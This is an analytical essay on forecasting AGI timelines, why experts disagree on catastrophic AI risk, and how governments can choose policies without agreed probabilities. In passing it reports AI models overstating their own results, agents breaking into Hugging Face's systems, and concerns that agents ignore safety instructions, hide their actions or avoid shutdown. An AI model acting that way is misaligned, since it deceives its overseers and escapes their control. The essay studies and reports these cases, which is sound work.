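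Secrecy matters most near a threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

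### Conflicting reports of acceleration

Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

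In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

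METR and Epoch AI could both be right. AI can save a company's engineers weeks of coding and let them run more experiments even if it can't invent a good method itself. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included every developer's models. DeepMind's two statements are harder to reconcile. AI's contribution may have grown between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that had not yet raised the overall pace. An interview without the underlying data deserves less weight than METR's eleven-week study, but that study covers only one company.

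These explanations lead to very different forecasts for the next year or so. If AI mainly saves engineering time, progress could slow again when the shortage of good research ideas becomes the main obstacle. If models soon learn to supply the ideas as well, the acceleration could continue.

### AGI has no fixed finish line

AI improves unevenly. Models can be excellent at some kinds of work and poor at others, so the date when they match people depends on how many kinds of work the definition includes. They might do "most economically valuable work" years before they do "virtually all cognitive tasks". Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt at a precise scale, which scores models on ten areas of human cognition, including reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. A forecaster who extrapolates from these scores to 100% is therefore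 predicting when developers will fix the weakest area.

Forecasting questions need answers that someone can check. Some questions define AGI as passing a specific set of tests, which is usually easier than achieving AGI in the broad sense and so tends to produce earlier forecast dates. Others rely on a person's judgment, as in the tournament question about whether Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists. Forecasters then have to predict both the technology and how someone will use the term "AGI" years from now.

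The term "slow takeoff" causes similar confusion. Bostrom calls the move from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards. Two advisers could both tell a minister to expect a slow takeoff and have very different futures in mind.

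### Forecasts change behaviour

AI progress is hard to predict partly because forecasts can affect it. A forecast that AGI is close can persuade investors to pay for more chips, which may bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues estimate that large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, partly in the expectation of transformative AI. The companies lose this money if they are wrong, but their spending may not be independent evidence for short timelines, because some of the biggest investors also publish the boldest forecasts. A company may also spend heavily on an outcome it considers unlikely because it fears that a competitor will achieve it first.

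Forecasts can also slow the progress they predict. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of developing its successors. If governments or companies acted on such a warning, progress might fall short of the forecast behind it. Critics could then call the forecast alarmist, while its defenders could say that it had prompted the slowdown. An AI treaty would create this problem by design, because its parties would sign it expecting rapid progress and, if it succeeded, would never see that progress.

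### Where each forecasting method fails

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI and found serious limits in all of them:

| Method | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Researchers give dates or probabilities | Answers change with the wording; in a limited set of past predictions, people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asked |
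| Prediction market or platform | Many people bet or submit forecasts | Checkable questions favour narrow targets; few people want to tie up money for decades |
| Compute model | Analysts estimate how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have it | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
| Trend extrapolation | Analysts extend a measured trend | It misses breakthroughs and plateaus |

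The dates that compute models give depend heavily on their inputs. Cotra's 2020 model compared AI training with the computing done by the human brain and gave a median date of about 2050. Later analysts updated the figures for hardware and algorithmic progress in similar models and got dates around 2030. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI, under a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

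Different forecasting methods have moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents, bettors and modellers all see the same new models and read many of the same charts, so one misleading chart can mislead all of them.

Using AI to forecast AI progress has not yet solved the problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific events from eight disciplines. GPT-5.4 correctly chose the method behind an advance from a list of options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also tended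 to predict dates later than the real ones. The best models have improved since then, but these results are a reason to test them before trusting their forecasts.

### What can be forecast, and for how long

Some inputs to AI have been much steadier than its effects. Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Companies have to order chips and build data centres before using them, so anyone who tracks orders and construction can foresee much of the supply for the next year or two. At these rates, compute would grow by a factor of 16 to 36 over two years, a range narrow enough to plan with, but by a factor of one million to sixty million over ten years. Companies would struggle to pay for even the lower figure unless chips became vastly cheaper, so growth will probably slow at some point during a long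 treaty.

Developers can also predict how a model's error rate in training will fall as they add compute and data. These relationships, known as scaling laws, have held across increases of several orders of magnitude. They are of limited use for policy, because an error rate at predicting text does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or run a laboratory. Training data may also run short. One estimate cited by Sarma and colleagues is that language models will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Researchers disagree about how well AI-generated text can replace it.

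Capability trends have been useful for forecasting about a year ahead, provided that forecasters gave a range. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI agents might complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if the seven-month doubling time held, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. Public models had reached 27-hour tasks by November 2026, and with a 3.6-month doubling time they would reach a 40-hour working week in about January 2027, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The faster projection was about right, but forecasters could not tell from the data available in early 2026 which of the two to believe.

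## How far apart are experts on catastrophic risk, and why?

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1% to over 99%. Some of this spread arises because surveys ask different people about different events. A large gap remains even when everyone answers the same question, and much of it seems to come from different assumptions about unprecedented events. When researchers had opponents debate the risk for eight weeks, the two sides barely changed their views. A scientific panel that advises the United Nations warns that if governments wait for better evidence, it could arrive too late to use.

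### The estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, one of the largest on the subject. Hadshar set out the AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's monthly panel covered the subject in its ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. The last estimate in the table comes from one person, Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

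| Who | When | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 655 other AI researchers | October 2023 | The same | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
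| 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | June–October 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Experts on the monthly panel | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
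| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |

Other well-known estimates come from interviews and social media. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the risk at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, estimates 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

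### Answers to different questions

The outcomes in the table differ in severity. A catastrophe that met the panel's 10% threshold would kill more than 800 million people, but the survivors could rebuild. Superforecasters in the tournament thought such a catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction, and the experts thought it four times as likely. Disempowerment is harder to define, because people could lose control of their future without anyone dying. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

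The safety leaders' question did not mention AI either, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count even if AI played no part in it. Most of the group probably had AI in mind, but given the wording, their 25% is an upper limit on their estimate of the risk from AI alone.

Each of the monthly panel's figures is conditional on a particular pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Combining the figures into a single number requires odds for the scenarios. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. However, those odds are older than the risk forecasts, and a commenter on the announcement argues that it misreports the experts' answers.

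The tournament's and the panel's questions are the most similar. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die, with no assumption about how fast AI would advance. In 2026 the panel's experts gave 10%, assuming that AI would equal the best humans by 2030. AI had advanced faster than expected in between, so the same people might have given a much higher figure the second time. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the tournament's figure is based on only 30 experts.

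Averages also hide much of the disagreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the AI Impacts data and found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean to more than three times the median. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but a government that gave every researcher's view equal weight would use the mean and treat the risk as more than three times as large.

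Wording changes the answers even among similar people. AI Impacts asked a further 661 researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. The 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a specific route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

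Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how researchers asked the question. Graduates who were first shown the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates. AI researchers work with numbers and may be harder to sway, but a treaty drafter should not give much weight to the difference between 5% and 10%.

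Language models' estimates of the risk vary far less than researchers' do. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who consulted several chatbots could mistake their similar answers for a consensus among people.

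### Reasons for alarm and for doubt

Irving does not claim that his 50% is precise. He uses it to convey that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved, and he does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He thinks survival depends on what AI can do, what motivates it and how people act over the next two to ten years.

According to Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He accepts that it might take 10 to 20, because models could remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgment. But he thinks people put too much weight on that obstacle. He also thinks AI companies' safety plans might work, but he worries that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects, so nobody knows whether the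 plans would work for superintelligence.

Irving's argument is a good reason to doubt any low estimate, but a weaker reason to choose 50%, because even odds are not a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone just as unsure about the same debates could start from the fact that no technology has ever killed everyone, and arrive at 1%.

Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, is one of the best-known sceptics. He agrees with Hinton that any figure is a guess, but Axios quotes him as calling an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can choose the goals they give a machine. The tournament's superforecasters partly agreed with his comparison. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about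 five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

Sceptics in the tournament gave fuller reasons, which Hadshar collected from the teams' written arguments:

- An AI that tried to kill everyone would face enormous practical problems. Millions of people live in remote places, and it would gain little by hunting them down.
- People would defend themselves, and AI might strengthen their defences as well as the attack.
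- AI systems would have no ill intent, and one that wanted resources might look for them in space.
- Governments and companies would see the danger of putting AI in charge of critical systems and refuse to do it.

Other participants answered most of these points. They argued that an AI might harm people without ill will, for example by using up resources they need or by acting first to stop them from switching it off. It could choose among many methods, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Companies would hand over critical systems because AI would run them much more efficiently. They also said that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI.

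The argument about remote communities is a strong reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and it has little bearing on permanent loss of control, so a government could fully accept the argument and still want a treaty.

Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. In the monthly panel's ninth round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

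Experts also expected rapid progress to cause other kinds of harm. They forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress was rapid, compared with $46 billion if it was slow. With rapid progress, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Governments would not need to settle the argument about extinction to make an agreement aimed at any of these harms.

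### Who answers, and what they have read

A survey of AI safety leaders will produce high figures because people who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. Even within that group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University gave a median of between 40% and 60% before it began. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on almost the same question.

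Selection can also lower the figures. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group, and many have long discussed forecasts with one another. Researchers who believe that AI might end humanity may be less likely to spend their careers building it. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts invited took its survey, though its organisers checked for signs that this had skewed the results and found none large enough to matter much.

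Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57, though the sample had only about ten safety researchers.

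Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It describes the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, which covers methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

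Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which could also explain the link. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views hardly changed, whichever passage they read. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but sceptics who spent weeks on the arguments did not change theirs either.

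### How much depends on pace

Forecasts of risk depend partly on forecasts of progress. The monthly panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity within a five-year period as follows:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI in the slow-progress case and about two-thirds in the rapid-progress case.

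Different expectations about the pace of AI progress do not fully explain the disagreement about risk. In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

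Under the same assumption but with a deadline of 2200, the groups' estimates were closer, at 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The groups seem to disagree less about whether AGI is dangerous than about how soon after its arrival the danger would come. Only 23 experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios mean little.

Expectations about the pace of AI progress explain even less of the disagreement among people who work on AI safety. Among the 59 leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25.

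### Attempts to close the gap

The 2022 tournament encouraged participants to persuade one another by offering prizes for good written arguments. For questions about distant years, it also used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points by predicting what other participants will forecast. This gave them an incentive to understand views they did not share. Even so, few people changed their minds, and the groups' final estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight.

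The best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the expert figure comes from five people and the superforecasters' advantage came from being good at predicting one another. The Forecasting Research Institute found that neither side was more accurate on questions that have already resolved.

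In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

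Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and debating online and in video calls. They were looking for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The median sceptic initially put the probability of that catastrophe at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort are poor explanations for the gap. Unfamiliarity with safety arguments is also a poor explanation, at least for these sceptics.

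One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such abilities. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power.

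The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

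The two groups' dates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. Both groups argued from past cases. As Knight recognised, such arguments depend on which cases count as similar, and the historical record does not show whether superintelligence is more like a new machine or a new species.

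Forecasters who start with different estimates can still disagree after seeing a great deal of the same evidence. Suppose one puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises the sceptic's estimate to about 1% and the other's to about 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 to about 76 percentage points, even though they agree completely on what the evidence means. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

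One commenter on the study argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a bad sign for its argument. Another replied, in effect, that the concerned group has to make a long argument, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. This reply explains why the arguments are long, but it does not make them more reliable.

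*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the work in *Risk Analysis*. The groups came from opposite ends of the debate, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to the many experts in between. The project also ended in spring 2023, before AI agents had done anything like what they did in 2026.

### Evidence that may come too late

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees a danger in governments waiting for demonstrations, even if these persuade sceptics where arguments fail. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025 to document scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the panel wrote that governments cannot regulate AI well without scientific evidence, but if they wait until the evidence is clear, they may have no time left to use it.

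How serious the dilemma is depends on how long before the harm a clear warning comes and how long governments take to respond. If states needed three years to negotiate and ratify an agreement, a warning two years before the harm would come too late. A single government can act faster, as the United States did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasters on the monthly panel disagreed about the likely timing, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

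The dilemma shows that a lack of clear evidence is not proof of safety. But it does not prove that governments should act early, because clear evidence would also be missing if the danger did not exist.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Researchers had long warned about this combination, and it had now occurred outside the laboratory.

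The breach gave governments important evidence before any catastrophe, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the dilemma, but the evidence was unclear. The panel's default interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would largely fix the first problem, while the second might require limits on how developers train AI. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Sceptics can still interpret the breach as a security failure that people contained, while those who were already worried can interpret it as an early version of something worse.

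Reassuring evidence can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that it would have detected a higher risk. As models become more capable, the main reason for METR's agreement weakens, and evaluators will have to rely more on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

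## How can governments decide without agreed probabilities?

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk range from under 1% to over 50%, and weeks of argument barely change them, so governments may have to choose a policy before experts agree. They can work out how high the risk would need to be to justify limits on AI, or they can use decision rules that need no probabilities. The results of these rules can depend on which futures and policies an adviser lists. Timing also matters, because acting and waiting can each rule out options that a government would later want.

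### The break-even probability

Economists usually compare policies by expected cost. They multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limits on AI cost 2 units in lost business, slower research and inspections. A catastrophe costs 100 units and has probability *p* without limits, which would halve that probability. The expected cost is then 100*p* without limits and 2 + 50*p* with them. Limits have the lower expected cost when 50*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 4%.

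In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. If the probability that would justify acting lies between those estimates, two ministers who agreed on every cost could reach opposite decisions by trusting different groups.

The break-even probability is the cost of the limits divided by the expected saving if catastrophe were otherwise certain (here 2 ÷ 50). It moves a long way when one assumption changes:

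| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Limits cost 1 unit | 2% |
| Limits cost 10 units | 20% |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 units | 0.4% |
| Limits remove nine-tenths of the risk | 2.2% |
| Limits remove a tenth of the risk | 20% |
| Limits increase the risk | Limits never pay |

How bad a catastrophe would be is partly an ethical judgment. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put the loss from extinction at a million units, and the break-even probability would fall to four in a million. Almost any precaution would then seem worthwhile, even precautions that contradict each other. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify nearly any amount of spending on safety.

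Surveys provide the least information about how much the limits would reduce the risk. Most include questions about how likely a catastrophe is, but not about how much a given policy would change that likelihood. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies.

A government that is unsure whom to believe can take a weighted average of both sides' estimates. The eight-week debate in 2023 ended with median estimates of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Equal weights give about 10%. The concerned group needs only about a fifth of the weight for the average to exceed 4%, so a government can think the sceptics are probably right and still find that limits are worthwhile. Officials would then argue about the weights, and nobody has a tested way to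 set them.

### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The table below uses the same costs and adds another policy. Under this policy, a government spends half a unit on inspectors, legal powers and technical staff, then imposes limits only if it gets a clear warning. In the two dangerous futures, catastrophe is certain without limits and 50% likely with them.

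| Policy | AI proves safe | AI is dangerous, with a warning in time | AI is dangerous, with no warning in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Limits now | 2 | 52 | 52 |
| Prepare, and limit if warned | 0.5 | 52.5 | 100.5 |

Under *maximin*, a government compares policies by their worst outcomes and picks the least bad. The worst costs here are 100, 52 and 100.5, so it would pick limits now. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, which makes it attractive when nobody can agree on probabilities.

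But maximin leads to the same choice even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. It also favors limits at any cost up to 50 units, just as if danger were certain. And its result can change when the table is redrawn. The 52 is the average of a cost of 2 if the limits work and 102 if they fail. If those two cases had separate columns, the worst cost would be 102 with limits and 100 without, so maximin would favor no limits even though no fact about AI had changed.

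*Minimax regret* favors the policy with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available. The largest regret for limits now is 2 units, which occurs if AI proves safe. For no limits it is 48, the difference between 100 and 52, which occurs if AI is dangerous. For preparing it is 48.5, so this rule also favors limits now. It is less extreme than maximin because it favors limits only if they cost no more than 25 units, the same ceiling that an expected-cost calculation gives at even odds of danger. Using separate columns for limits that work and limits that fail would not change the result.

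Calculating regret requires the sizes of the costs, not just their ranking. The rule's choice also depends on which policies are listed. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme to build AI faster, which gains 60 units if AI proves safe and costs 130 if it is dangerous. Every other policy now has a large regret in the safe future, because it missed the 60-unit gain. The largest regrets become 60 for no limits, 62 for limits now, 60.5 for preparing and 78 for the crash programme. Minimax regret switches to no limits, even though the crash programme has the largest regret of the four. Anyone who controls the list can therefore influence the result.

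### Testing policies across many futures

*Robust decision making*, a method that RAND researchers developed, uses probabilities without settling on one set. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, record where it does badly, and look for the conditions those failures have in common. They can then redesign the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

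Six combinations are enough to show the idea. Each figure in the last three columns is an expected cost, calculated from the payoff table:

| Probability that AI is dangerous | Chance of a timely warning if it is | No limits | Limits now | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 90% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 10% | 25.0 | 14.5 | 24.3 |
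| 25% | 90% | 25.0 | 14.5 | 14.7 |

Imposing limits now is never more than 1.5 units worse than the best policy. Having no limits does badly whenever danger is likely. Preparing does well except when danger is likely and a warning is unlikely, so a minister who prefers to prepare should ask how good the warnings would be.

Every row assumes that limits cost 2 units. If they cost 20, limits now would be the most expensive policy in all six rows. Analysts who never tested the higher figure would call the policy robust only because they had left out the case in which it fails. The method also needs a model that connects policies to outcomes. Researchers dispute what that model should be for AI, and running a mistaken model many times doesn't correct it.

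### Acting in stages

*Adaptive pathways* are plans with several steps. Planners choose a first step, pick indicators to monitor, and agree which reading should start the next step. Flood planners use this method because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. They can build a modest wall now, keep the land behind it free for a larger one, and decide on the larger wall when the water reaches an agreed level.

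Preparing is a simple pathway of this kind, and its value depends on how likely a timely warning is. With a 90% chance of a timely warning, preparing is the cheapest of the three policies when the probability of danger is between about 1.2% and 22%. With a 50% chance, the range shrinks to 2.1–5.8%. If the chance of a timely warning is below about 26%, preparing is never the cheapest.

A pathway needs signposts that change well before the harm occurs, and a government that can respond in the time left. Both are doubtful for AI, because companies hold much of the best evidence and tests become less informative over time. A plan with signposts can also reassure ministers who don't intend to act on them. A government could also start with limits rather than preparation, and loosen them as evidence of safety improved.

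### Irreversible choices

Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, *option value*. It is greatest when a government expects to learn a lot and cannot undo its choice. In the example, with a 5% probability of danger and a 90% chance of warning, the expected loss is 3.3 units if the government prepares and waits for a warning, and 4.5 if it imposes limits now, so waiting is better by 1.2 units. With a 10% chance of warning, waiting is worse by 0.8 units.

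People who oppose early regulation often argue that waiting keeps options open. The policy analyst Dean Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that nobody yet knows enough about AI's shape or economics to govern it. Early rules might address rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, or regulate models by compute when they should regulate companies. They might also create institutions that AI companies later capture and that then obstruct better rules. The essay *Radical Optionality* objects that the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology until its makers show it is safe, gives little guidance on what to restrict. It proposes instead that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they gain the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later.

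A pause might also be hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent AI progress depends on investment, and that investors who lost confidence during a pause would be slow to return. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Investment probably would fall, but wolajacy gives little reason to think it would stay low for good, and past slumps in AI research have all ended.

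The same reasoning can support early limits. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that governments can monitor advanced AI only while it needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware could make superintelligence cheap enough within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible. Small groups, including terrorists, might then be able to build it. In that case, governments that waited too long would lose the option to impose limits, even if they had hired inspectors in the meantime.

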